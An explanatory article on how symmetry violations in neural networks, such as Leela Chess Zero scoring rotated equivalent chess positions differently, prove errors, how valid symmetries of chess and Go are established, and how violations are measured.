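# Symmetry violations in neural networks: what they show about generalisation and exploitability

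## What a symmetry is, and what breaking one proves

A symmetry of a task is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged, or changes it in a known way. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a left-right flip, and a molecule keeps its energy when it rotates in empty space. Neural networks learn from examples, and ordinary training does not guarantee that they will respect these symmetries. A network violates a symmetry when its answers to two inputs related by that symmetry differ in a way the symmetry does not allow. This proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, even if the tester does not know the correct one.

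Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), an open-source chess program far stronger than any human, violates a symmetry of chess. When a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, the pieces move the same way whichever way the board faces, so turning the board cannot change who ought to win. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) shows such a position in which turning the board drastically changes Leela's estimate of the winning chances. Across this example and a second, in which the board is mirrored, the estimate changes by up to 69%. Even a beginner who doesn't know which side is ahead can tell that Leela has misjudged at least one of the two boards.

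### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

The vocabulary of symmetry is easy to learn from Go, a two-player game on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, because the board has no preferred direction. Eight transformations carry the board onto itself. One leaves everything in place, three turn the board by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and four reflect it across the vertical midline, the horizontal midline or either diagonal. Together they form a *group*, which here means a set of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a member of the set, doing nothing is a member, and every member can be undone by a member. (The formal definition, as in *Learning Equivariant Functions via Quadratic Forms* (2025), adds a condition on how three operations combine, which transformations satisfy automatically.) For example, a clockwise quarter turn followed by a left-right flip equals a reflection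 in one diagonal. The order matters, because flipping first and then turning gives a reflection in the other diagonal.

The *orbit* of a position is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. Most Go positions have an orbit of eight boards. The empty board has an orbit of one, because every transformation leaves it unchanged, and a board with a single stone in a corner has an orbit of four. Go's 361 possible first moves fall into 55 orbits, so a player has 55 essentially different first moves to choose from.

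Let f be a network, x a position, g one of the eight transformations and gx the transformed position. The network is *invariant* if f(gx) = f(x) for every x and g. An estimate of Black's chance of winning should be invariant. A recommended move should instead turn or reflect with the board. If the best move is in the top right corner, a clockwise quarter turn should take it to the bottom right. This property is *equivariance*, f(gx) = g f(x), which means that transforming the board and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then transforming its output. *Geometric Algebra for Neural Networks* (2026) describes invariance as the special case in which g does nothing to the output.

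Both conditions are worth requiring only when the transformation is a symmetry of the task. King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, give the example of a handwritten 6, which is still a 6 when tilted slightly but should be read as a 9 when turned by 180 degrees. A digit reader invariant to every rotation would give the 6 and the 9 the same label, so it would get at least one of them wrong.

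### Why a mismatch is proof of error

Suppose a network gives scores a and b to two equivalent positions, and the scores differ by d. Call the correct score y. Nobody needs to know y, so long as both positions share it. The distance from a to b cannot be greater than the distance from a to y plus the distance from y to b, which is the triangle inequality:

d = |a − b| ≤ |a − y| + |y − b|

Two numbers that add up to at least d cannot both be smaller than d/2. So at least one of the scores is wrong by d/2 or more.

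Leela's scores run from −1 (the player to move loses) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (that player wins). If it scored a board at 0.6 and the rotated board at −0.2, then d would be 0.8 and at least one of the scores would be off by at least 0.4. The larger error would be exactly 0.4 only if the true value y were halfway between the scores, at 0.2. But with best play from both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so y must be 1, 0 or −1. The larger error is smallest if the position is a draw, and the first score is then off by 0.6.

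Nearly every score is wrong by this standard, because a program that cannot calculate to the end of the game has to estimate. A score of 0.3 for both boards would miss the true value but might still be a sensible estimate. Giving one board 0.6 and the other −0.2 is a worse error. Uncertainty can justify either score, but not both, because the boards are the same position in everything that matters to the game.

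A similar bound for yes-or-no answers appears in *Symmetry breaking in geometric quantum machine learning in the presence of noise* (2024). It depends on how often the model gives an input and its mirror image different labels. If this happens for 10% of such pairs, accuracy over all the pairs is at most 95%, because exactly one label in each mismatched pair is right. Accuracy can be well below the bound, as with a model that guesses at random. It gives different labels on half the pairs, so its bound is 75%, but its accuracy is 50%.

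Software testers arrived at the same idea because they often have to test programs whose correct output nobody can specify, which they call the oracle problem. One way round it is to use a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that links the correct outputs for related inputs and that a tester can check without knowing those outputs. Some of these rules come from symmetries, but others don't. For example, Fluri and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A single violation of such a rule proves that the model has made an error, but doesn't show which of its answers is wrong. Proving that a model never violates the rule is usually very hard.

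### Why passing proves so little

A chess program that gives every position a score of 0 satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for every rotation, reflection or other transformation a tester might try, but its scores are useless for judging a position. A program that named the wrong winner in every position would pass too. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing programs that learn by trial and error, states that satisfying metamorphic relations such as this one is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes a related point about methods that explain a model's predictions. A method whose output never depends on the input is trivially invariant, but its explanations are almost useless.

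A little algebra shows exactly what the test misses. Write m for the midpoint of the two scores a and b. Their average squared error is then

½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² = (m − y)² + (d/2)²

The second term on the right is the violation, which a tester can compute from the outputs alone. The first term is the error the two answers share, and comparing them doesn't reveal it. With scores of 0.6 and −0.2 and a true value of 0, the average squared error is 0.20, and the violation contributes 0.16 of that. The program that always answers 0 has no violation, so all of its error is in the first term.

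So forcing a model to be consistent does not by itself make it good. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) turns this into a test for models that predict what will happen after a robot receives a command. Engineers can write the same command as a target position or as a change from the current one. Making predictions constant over an orbit always reduces their spread, but if it also reduces accuracy, that is evidence against the proposed invariance. The paper also explains why we should expect violations. Training rewards whatever helps to predict the training data, so if an accident of notation helps, a network that uses it will score better than one that ignores it. An accident of board orientation could presumably help in the same way.

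### How a game program chooses a move

Most of the game programs discussed here descend from AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Leela began as an open-source version of AlphaZero. These programs have two parts.

One part is the *policy and value network*. It takes a position as input and returns a probability for each possible move (the policy) and a single number that estimates the result of the game (the value). These are initial estimates, though a program could play quite well by always choosing the most probable move.

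The other part, tree search, tests the first impression by looking ahead. It runs many short simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good values so far, or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result goes into a running average for every move on the path that led there. Promising moves get more simulations, and a move that looked good at first gets fewer if the search finds a strong reply to it. The program then plays the move that it tried most often. The number of positions it examines is its number of *visits*, and more visits generally mean stronger play. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for each move of its training games.

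Silver and colleagues note that a network's evaluations contain spurious errors, which tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions. Older chess programs use the best reply at each step instead of an average, which can carry the largest error up to the final decision. Averaging should therefore reduce a network's symmetry violations, but it may not remove them. Leela's conflicting scores for the rotated board came after a search.

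The network learns from games that the program plays against itself, starting from random play. Training moves the network's value towards the actual result and its policy towards the choices that the search made. If the value predicts how the program itself will fare, two different scores for equivalent boards could both be accurate, because the program might really play worse on the rotated one. The fault would then lie in the program's moves rather than its scores. Fluri and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by treating Leela's score as a prediction of the result under optimal play. A companion post, *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, describes the win probability as the key quantity behind Leela's decisions, so errors in it matter.

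The details of the recipe have changed more since 2017 than its outline. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a Leela network that processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes words. It still has a policy output and a value output, and it still works with a search. The new design added over 100 points to Leela's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish, the usual champion, in major computer tournaments.

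### The rules that decide which way is up

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the points where the lines cross, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a *chain*, and the empty points next to a chain are its *liberties*. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, one on the edge three, and one in the corner two. When the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, the whole chain is captured and comes off the board. A chain can close into a loop, and the best-known attack on Go programs relies on such chains. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. All of these rules depend only on which points are neighbours. Rotations and reflections keep neighbours together, so all eight are symmetries of the game.

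The rules of chess break the symmetries of its square board. Most pieces move alike in all directions, but pawns move only forward, towards the opponent. A pawn may also advance two squares on its first move, and it becomes a stronger piece when it reaches the far edge. If the board is turned upside down, every pawn heads the wrong way. Castling, a special move in which the king and a rook move together, is allowed only if neither has moved before. It works differently on the two sides of the board, so it also breaks the left-right reflection. Without pawns and castling, all eight symmetries would hold. (A quarter turn swaps the light and dark squares, but no rule depends on their colour.) Silver and colleagues therefore did not build board symmetries into AlphaZero, although DeepMind's earlier Go program had used all eight.

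### From a wrong answer to a lost game

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately found or altered to make a model get it wrong, typically through a change that should make no difference. A rotated chess position is an adversarial example if a tester searched for one that Leela would misjudge. The term describes a single input, whether or not that input would ever come up in practice.

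*Exploitability* measures how much the best possible opponent gains against a whole player, beyond what perfect play on both sides would give. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, perfect play gives each side an average of zero. Someone who always plays rock loses a point every round to an opponent who always plays paper, so their exploitability is 1. Someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to the same opponent. Only a player who picks among all three at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

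Nobody can compute the best possible opponent in chess or Go, so researchers use an *adversarial policy*, a player trained only to beat one particular program. Whatever the player gains beyond the result of perfect play is a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The player may be very weak against other opponents.

Whether a program violates symmetries doesn't determine whether it can be exploited. A program that scores every position at 0 never violates a symmetry, but almost anyone could beat it. Another program might score a board at 0.9 and its rotation at 0.5 but lose nothing, because it chooses the same winning move on both.

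A violation therefore proves an error but leaves open whether the model will also fail on other unfamiliar inputs and whether an opponent can exploit the failure. Middlegames without pawns are rare in real chess, so Leela's mistake there might be isolated and harmless. It might also mean that the network has learned patterns tied to one orientation of the board and will make mistakes wherever those patterns don't hold. To exploit the failure, an opponent has to steer a real game into the misjudged position, and the wrong score has to lead to a wrong move.

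## Deciding which symmetries really hold

A mismatch between two answers proves an error only if the two inputs are equivalent, so a tester has to establish that first. The tester lists the transformations that might be symmetries, checks each one against the rules and against everything the program receives as input, and discards those that fail or restricts them to the inputs where they hold.

A transformation of a board game's positions is a symmetry if every legal move in the original position has a legal counterpart in the transformed one, corresponding moves lead to corresponding positions, and corresponding finished games have the same result. Positions related by a symmetry are equivalent, and must have the same value with best play. One move from the end, the player has the same choice of results on both boards, so the values match. The same argument applies one move earlier, and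 so on back to the start. The argument fails if even one legal move has no counterpart.

The input usually contains more than the current board. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero's network the last eight board positions and the colour of the player to move. In chess it also received the castling rights (whether each side may still castle), the number of times the position had occurred and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Both counts can affect the result, because a game is drawn when a position occurs for the third time or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. A valid test therefore leaves these counts unchanged and transforms the earlier boards along with the current one.

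Leela's network should receive every board from the side of the player to move, but an early version mistakenly turned only the current board, not the earlier ones. A Leela developer recalls in Shawul, Richardson and Whittington's forum thread *A0 subtlety* (2019) that the bug probably wasted some of the network's capacity, though the program "somehow still worked".

### Go

All eight rotations and reflections of the Go board pass the check, provided that the board history is transformed in the same way. Go forbids some moves that would recreate an earlier position, so which moves are legal depends partly on the earlier boards. If a tester transforms only the current board, the network receives a sequence that no real game could produce, and a changed answer doesn't show that the network violates the symmetry.

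Exchanging the colours in Go is a valid symmetry only if the player to move is switched and the compensation points go to Black. White normally receives these points, called *komi* and often set at 7.5, because Black has the advantage of moving first. Suppose a game ends with Black 5 points ahead on the board, so that White wins by 2.5 after komi. If a tester swaps the colours of the stones but leaves komi unchanged, White is 5 points ahead on the board and wins by 12.5, when the correct counterpart is a win for Black by 2.5. AlphaZero's Go network has no input for komi, so a tester cannot give it the exchanged position and should drop this symmetry for that program.

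In some games, no adjustment makes the two sides interchangeable. In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) trained a program on a historical board game in which 16 attackers face 8 defenders and a king. The sides have different pieces and goals, so Lees and Matiisen gave the network separate policy and value outputs for each side.

### Chess

To exchange the colours in a chess position, a tester reflects the board top to bottom, recolours every piece and switches the player to move. Castling rights also change owner, as does any right to capture *en passant*, a special capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares. With these changes, the symmetry holds for every position.

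A score may still have to change sign, depending on whose side it describes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as chess evaluators, gives scores from White's point of view, so an advantage of a quarter of a pawn should become a disadvantage of the same size. Leela gives scores from the point of view of the player to move, so its score should stay the same. Mixing up the two conventions makes consistent scores look like violations.

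The other transformations hold only in some positions:

| Game | Transformation | When it holds | What must change with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Any rotation or reflection | Always | Earlier boards |
| Go | Colour exchange | If the program accepts the adjusted komi | Earlier boards, player to move, owner of the komi |
| Chess | Colour exchange with top-bottom reflection | Always | Earlier boards, player to move, castling rights, en passant square |
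| Chess | Left-right reflection | No castling rights | Earlier boards, en passant square |
| Chess | Colour exchange with half-turn | No castling rights | Earlier boards, player to move, en passant square |
| Chess | Rotation, top-bottom reflection or diagonal reflection, without colour exchange | No pawns and no castling rights | Earlier boards |

Castling rights matter, for example, when White has a king on e1 and a rook on a1, Black has a king on d8 and a rook on b2, and it is White's move. If White has the right to castle, the king can move to c1 and the rook to d1, following the rule described in The Chess Variant Pages. The white rook then checks the black king along the d column, while the white king attacks the rook on b2. Black has to deal with the check and loses the rook, and a king and rook win against a lone king.

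Reflecting the board left to right puts White's king on d1 and rook on h1, and Black's king on e8 and rook on g2. White cannot castle, because the king is not on e1, and has no other way to win the rook. With best play the game is a draw, so the reflected position is worth 0 to White, while the original is worth 1, even though the boards look like mirror images.

In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns, a position and its left-right mirror image may not be equivalent even if both have castling rights. The king can start on either half of the board, but castling always ends on the same fixed squares. *NNUE Question*, a forum exchange between syzygy and Shawul (2020), includes a mirrored pair in which castling gives checkmate on one board but not on the other. The symmetry holds again once the castling rights are gone.

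When a program's input includes earlier boards, a symmetry must also hold for them. *Randomly flip training positions* (Ttl, 2019), a proposed change to Leela's training code, reflected positions left to right whenever castling was no longer possible. But a player might have castled a move or two before, and the reflected history then showed a king castling from the wrong square. Ttl's revised version also checked where the kings stood on the oldest board in the history.

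Symmetries copied from another game need the same checks. Stockfish's first neural network used a design from shogi (Japanese chess) that switched sides by rotating the board 180 degrees. This does no harm in shogi because shogi has no castling. In chess, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, the rotation moves a white king on e1 to d8, although Black's king starts on e8. Birchfield notes in *NNUE flip vs rotate in Minic/Igel/Rubichess/etc* that a later version of the code replaced the rotation with a reflection.

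### The same object, a different question

Outside games there is often no rulebook, and whether a transformation is a symmetry depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Many molecules have a mirror-image form that no rotation can turn into the original. The two forms have the same energy in isolation, so a model that predicts energy should predict the same value for both. But a model that predicts smell has to distinguish the two forms of carvone, because one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. They smell different because the receptors in the nose are not mirror-symmetric.

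Whether turning a handwritten 6 upside down breaks a symmetry depends on how the correct label is defined. If the label is the digit a reader would see, the half-turn changes it from 6 to 9. If it is the digit the writer wrote, it remains 6 at any angle, even though the image now resembles a 9. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, treating the correct answer as symmetric but the data as asymmetric.

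### When the data are less symmetric than the answer

Baseballs appear in photographs at every angle, but coffee mugs are usually upright. An upside-down mug is still a mug, so rotation is a symmetry of the correct answer even though it is not a symmetry of the data. Lawrence and colleagues call this *distributional symmetry breaking*. It means that p(x) ≠ p(gx) for some input x and some transformation g in the group, where p(x) is the probability of x in the data.

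This matters for repairs because a model can learn to use the usual orientation as a clue. Both data augmentation (training on transformed copies of the examples) and an equivariant architecture (one built so that the symmetry holds whatever the network learns) remove that clue.

Lawrence and colleagues measure how asymmetric a dataset is by applying a random transformation to each example in one half of it and training a small network to tell the two halves apart. They then test the network on new examples. If all orientations are equally common, it can do no better than 50%. If the data come in only one orientation and the transformations are random rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, the best possible score is 87.5%, because one in four rotations is by zero degrees and leaves the example unchanged. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network scored 86.9%.

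Orientations were also unevenly distributed in three-dimensional data. The score was about 94% on ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of everyday objects, and 98% on QM9, a collection of small organic molecules. The molecules' orientation has no physical meaning, and probably comes from the software that generated their coordinates.

Augmentation hurt on only some of these datasets when the test examples kept their usual orientation. On ModelNet40, accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, though without augmentation the model got only 17% right once the test objects were rotated. On MNIST, the loss was about one percentage point. But on QM7b, another molecular dataset with a strong preferred orientation, augmentation nearly halved the error in predicting the dipole moment (a measure of how a molecule's electric charge is distributed), even for molecules in their usual orientation. On QM9, it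 helped or did little harm for nearly all the properties tested.

The difference may depend on whether orientation predicts the answer. Lawrence and colleagues tested this by predicting the label from the orientation alone. Accuracy on ModelNet40 was 12.5%, against 8.9% after random rotation. On the original molecular data, orientation gave almost no advantage. When they aligned the QM7b molecules by their dipole moments, orientation strongly predicted the label, and an ordinary model without augmentation beat an equivariant one.

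That explains why augmentation might not harm the molecular models, but not why it helps them. The paper suggests that small groups of atoms recur at many angles within the molecules, so a model benefits from recognising them at any angle. The test for a preferred orientation supports this, scoring only 66% on fragments of QM9 molecules. But small patches of ModelNet40 objects also had little preferred orientation, and augmentation hurt performance on that dataset, so this can't be the whole explanation.

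The paper shows mathematically that augmentation can hurt even when the correct answer is perfectly symmetric. Suppose a linear model has n examples and d input features, of which d₀ are unaffected by the symmetry. If there are fewer features than examples (d < n − 1) and the fit has no penalty on large weights, full augmentation reduces the expected error from σ²d/(n − d − 1) to σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1), where σ² is the noise in the labels. With 101 examples, 50 features and 10 unaffected features, the error falls from σ² to σ²/9. But with more features than examples, which is closer to the case of large neural networks, augmentation can increase the error. This happens when a feature that depends on orientation is strongly correlated with one that determines the answer, because augmentation makes the first feature unusable.

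Chess has the same kind of asymmetry. Even after castling rights are gone, the kings and pawns tend to stand where ordinary openings and castling put them. In Ttl's first experiment, 41% of the positions were reflected, and a network correctly classified 89% of positions as reflected or not. Always guessing "not reflected" would have scored 59%. A Leela network trained with these reflections was about 21 Elo points weaker than one trained without them. Ttl then reflected only positions with fewer than 16 pieces and with both kings away from their starting and castling squares. A network trained this way was 8 Elo points stronger in one match and 17 in another, but Ttl thought these gains could be due to chance.

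A violation on a validly reflected chess position is still an error, however rarely that position comes up. The asymmetry of the data helps explain why the network makes the error and affects whether augmentation is a good fix.

### Exact and approximate symmetries

Engineers sometimes build in a symmetry that they know to be inexact. Stockfish's network had separate weights for each square the king could occupy. Tomasz Sobczyk, a Stockfish developer, tried reflecting the board whenever the king was on the left half, so the network only had to learn positions with the king on the right half. In the thread with syzygy and Shawul, he reports that this halved the size of the network with no visible loss of strength. Stockfish adopted the idea in 2021, along with other changes (Sobczyk, *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, 2021). The symmetry is inexact because reflection ignores castling rights, but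 the network had no input for them, and the search still considers castling.

An approximate symmetry that is good enough for playing can still mislead a tester. Suppose the correct scores for two inputs differ by at most e, and the program's scores differ by d. By the same triangle inequality as before, at least one of the program's scores is wrong by (d − e)/2 or more. For an exact symmetry, e is 0. For the castling pair above, e is 1, since one position is a win and the other a draw. A perfect program would score them 1 and 0, but a tester who assumed the reflection was an exact symmetry would wrongly conclude that at least one score was off by 0.5 or more.

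Fluri and colleagues mainly use strict relations, for which every violation is a real error. Looser relations can find more errors, but a person then has to check the results. One of their own chess tests is slightly loose. If Leela plays the move it recommends, its estimate of the result should stay only about the same, because uncertainty shrinks as the game nears its end. They expect a drift of around 1/N when N single moves remain, or 0.02 when 50 remain, and do not count differences that small as failures.

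A program can do some of the checking. Hu and colleagues kept a reflected pair only if Stockfish's scores for the two boards differed by at most 0.8 of a pawn and its estimated winning chances differed by at most 5 percentage points. This still let in many pairs whose original positions had castling rights. Such a filter is only as reliable as the engine it uses, and it is useless for testing the same engine because it removes the pairs on which the engine's evaluations differ most.

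## Measuring a violation

Suppose a tester runs a network on all eight versions of a Go position and gets these estimates of Black's chance of winning: 0.70, 0.66, 0.60, 0.64, 0.72, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.68. All eight should be equal. The size of the violation depends on the measure used, and every measure omits some information.

| Measure | Result for the eight scores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
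| Largest gap between two scores | 0.14 | Whether the other scores agree |
| Mean gap over all 28 pairs | 0.06 | Whether a few gaps are much larger |
| Variance (mean squared distance from the average) | 0.0021 | Which boards score too high or too low |
| Share of pairs more than 0.05 apart | 54% | How far past 0.05 the gaps go |
| Share of pairs more than 0.1 apart | 11% | All the smaller gaps |

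The mean gap between pairs of scores can make one large error look like many small ones. If seven of eight equivalent boards had the same score and the eighth differed by 0.24, the mean gap would be 0.06. The largest gap would reveal the discrepancy. It also gives the strongest lower bound on the error. Equivalent boards should have the same score, so at least one score must be wrong by 0.12 (half the largest gap) or more.

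But the largest gap tends to grow with the number of versions tested. Fluri and colleagues took the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections in one of their chess tests, and compared a single pair of boards in another. If each comparison independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the failure threshold, about 7% of positions would fail the first test and 1% would fail the second. Failure rates from the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

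The share of pairs that count as violations depends on the threshold, so Fluri and colleagues report it at six thresholds, from 0.05 to 1. A single threshold could have misled them, because the positions they found by deliberate search had fewer gaps above 0.05 than random positions did, but more above 0.5.

Reporting the error for each transformation separately also helps. *EquiVLA* (2026), which describes a way to make robot-control models respect rotations, gives the error at each of eight angles as well as the average. One partly repaired model had larger errors at angles halfway between quarter turns, which the average alone would not have shown.

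Finally, a gap is hard to interpret without a sensible scale. Stockfish gives its scores in hundredths of a pawn. Scores of 200 and −200 mean a likely win and a likely loss, while 200 and 600 both mean a likely win, even though each pair is 400 apart. Fluri and colleagues therefore converted Stockfish's scores to Leela's scale from −1 to 1. Even then the two programs' gaps were not comparable, because Leela's score reaches 1 only for a forced checkmate, while Stockfish's converted score reaches 1 whenever a win is likely enough.

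For outputs with no natural scale, *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) divides each difference by the size of the original output. This would be a poor choice for Leela, which scores a draw as 0, because dividing by a score near 0 inflates small differences.

### Comparing moves and probabilities

Before comparing two lists of move probabilities, the tester undoes the transformation so that each move lines up with its counterpart. A common measure of the remaining difference is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If move i has probability pᵢ on the original board and qᵢ on the transformed one, the divergence is

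KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence between two lists of move probabilities is zero only when the lists are identical. It also depends on the order in which they are compared. If the network gives two moves 99% and 1% on one board and 50% each on the other, the divergence is 0.64 in one direction and 1.61 in the other.

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, use KL divergence to test networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. They prefer it to comparing the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparing raw scores can indicate a violation when the predictions are identical. They also tried three other measures, including two that treat both lists of probabilities alike, and reached broadly the same conclusions about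 which symmetries the networks had learned.

The size of the divergence does not determine whether the program's preferred move changes. If the probabilities of two moves go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23, but the program still prefers the first move. If three moves have probabilities of 41%, 40% and 19%, swapping the first two probabilities changes the preferred move with a divergence of only 0.0002. A tester who cares about how the program plays should therefore also count how often the preferred move changes.

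A changed move is weaker evidence of error than a changed score, because a position has only one correct value but may have several equally good moves. A program that picks one of them on the original board and another on the rotated board has violated equivariance but has not necessarily made a mistake.

### How much of the error the violation explains

For squared error, variance has an advantage over the other measures: it is exactly the part of the error that orbit averaging would remove. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the scores over an orbit, m their average and y the correct score, which is the same for every version. Each error splits into two parts:

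aᵢ − y = (aᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(aᵢ − m)(m − y). The differences aᵢ − m add up to zero over the orbit, so the cross terms cancel, leaving

(1/n) Σ(aᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + (1/n) Σ(aᵢ − m)²

The mean squared error over the orbit equals the squared error of the orbit average plus the variance. The earlier formula for two boards is the case n = 2.

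Suppose the Go position above is a draw with best play, which is possible if komi is a whole number. The correct value is then 0.50. The eight scores average 0.65, so the squared error of the average is 0.15², or 0.0225. Adding the variance of 0.0021 gives 0.0246, the mean squared error of the individual scores. Averaging would remove only about 9% of this error, because all eight scores are too high.

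If Black were winning instead, the correct value would be 1 and the total error would be 0.1246. Averaging would still remove 0.0021, less than 2% of the total. So a tester can calculate how much error averaging would remove without knowing who is winning, but needs the correct value to calculate the percentage.

*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) calculates the percentage of error that averaging over rotations would remove in networks that learn about molecules from rotated examples. In three tasks, this percentage fell to 2% or less within the first 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. After a million training steps, it was as high as 6% at one stage of the generation process in a model that generates protein structures.

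A molecule can rotate in infinitely many ways, so Shen and colleagues sampled rotations at random and found that five to ten were usually enough for a stable estimate. The variance of N random samples underestimates the true variance on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Multiplying by N/(N − 1) corrects this. A Go tester can run all eight versions of a position and needs no correction.

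The identity is exact only for squared error. With other common penalties, such as the cross-entropy used to train classifiers, averaging the predictions still cannot increase the mean error over an orbit. But the reduction in error depends on the correct answer, so a tester cannot calculate it from the outputs alone.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, extend the result from one orbit to a whole task. They split any model f into its orbit average and a remainder that averages to zero over every orbit. If the correct answer respects the symmetry and all versions of an input are equally common, replacing f with its orbit average lowers the expected squared error on new inputs by exactly the mean squared size of the remainder. For example, in a task where x and −x have the same answer, the model f(x) = x² + 0.3x has orbit average x²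 and remainder 0.3x, so averaging lowers the expected squared error by the mean of (0.3x)².

The condition that all versions are equally common is essential, because averaging reduces the error over the whole orbit but can increase it in the orientation that actually occurs. If the Go position above always arrived in the orientation that scores 0.58, using the average of 0.65 instead would raise the squared error from 0.0064 to 0.0225.

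For linear models, Elesedy and Zaidi also calculate how large the gain should be. With more examples than features, normally distributed inputs and an ordinary least-squares fit, the expected gain is

σ²k/(n − d − 1)

with n examples, d features and label noise σ² as before, and k the number of dimensions that averaging removes. In the earlier case of 101 examples and 50 features, averaging that cancels 40 of the features cuts the expected error from σ² to σ²/5, against σ²/9 for full augmentation, which changes the fit itself. A reflection that reverses a single feature would save only σ²/50. A symmetry is worth more when it rules out more of what the model could otherwise have learned.

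### Continuous symmetries

A Go board has eight versions, but a photograph can turn by any angle. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how fast the output starts to go wrong as the transformation begins. They transform the input by a small amount t, run the network, undo the transformation on the output and take the rate of change at t = 0:

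Lf(x) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx)] at t = 0

When a network's output should stay the same under a transformation of its input, the *Lie derivative* is the rate at which the output changes as the transformation begins. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 + 0.2 sin θ when a photograph is turned by an angle θ. The derivative for the upright photograph is 0.2 per radian. To get a single number for a network, Gruver and colleagues average the squared derivative over the inputs and outputs.

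If the derivative is zero for every input and every direction of change, the network respects all the transformations that small steps can reach. But a real test covers only some inputs and can miss errors at larger angles. For example, if the probability after a turn of θ were 0.7 + 0.1 cos 4θ, the derivative would be zero for the upright photograph, but a 45-degree turn would lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.6. The method doesn't apply to board games, because no small turn maps the grid onto itself.

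Its main attraction is that it can trace a violation to particular layers of the network. If a layer h feeds into a layer f, the derivative of the pair is

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x)

where df describes how a small change in f's input changes its output. The first term is the violation that f introduces. The second is the violation from h, after f has amplified or weakened it. Repeating this step gives one contribution for each layer. The contributions add up to the total violation, but their sizes may not, because they can cancel. Two layers that contribute 3 and −2 give a total of 1.

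Gruver and colleagues traced much of the violation to *aliasing*. A grid of pixels cannot record detail finer than its spacing, so such detail appears as a false, coarser pattern. When the image shifts, the false pattern moves by the wrong distance, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Layers that reduce resolution cause aliasing. So do the simple nonlinear functions that nearly all networks apply to each value, because these functions create new fine detail. A test that shifts images by whole pixels can miss the effect of these functions entirely, but a test that shifts them by half a pixel reveals it.

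They also compared 410 image classifiers. The more accurate ones tended to respect shifts better. Transformers did as well as convolutional networks of similar accuracy, even though convolutional networks were designed to handle shifts by applying the same filters across the whole image. The comparison is dated, since it covers only models from 2022 and earlier. Later work has adapted and tested the method. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025), for example, applies it to signals recorded at different sampling frequencies.

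*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) tests the measure more critically. To undo a transformation on a hidden layer's output, a tester has to know how that output should transform, and usually nobody does. The paper applies a version of the measure that makes a standard assumption about this to four networks that process sets of points. A network built to respect rotations exactly got the worst result, 1.00, because the assumption was wrong for it. An untrained network got the best, 0.25, because its output hardly changed whatever was done to the input, including rotation.

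Their alternative, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), avoids the assumption. It measures how similar each input's features are to every other input's, then tests whether transforming all the inputs preserves this pattern. A result of 1 means the pattern is preserved. The shortfall from 1 was zero for the exact network, 0.009 for an ordinary network trained with augmentation, 0.042 for one trained without it and 0.46 for the untrained network.

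A CKA below 1 rules out exact equivariance only if the features should transform by a rotation or reflection of the feature space, and a CKA of 1 doesn't prove equivariance. Direct comparison is better for a final output such as a move or a winning chance, because the correct transformation is known.

### Separating violations from noise

Even a perfectly symmetric network can show small violations because computers round numbers. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) reports relative errors of about 0.0000003 to 0.000002 in a model built to be exact. A tester should ignore differences of this size.

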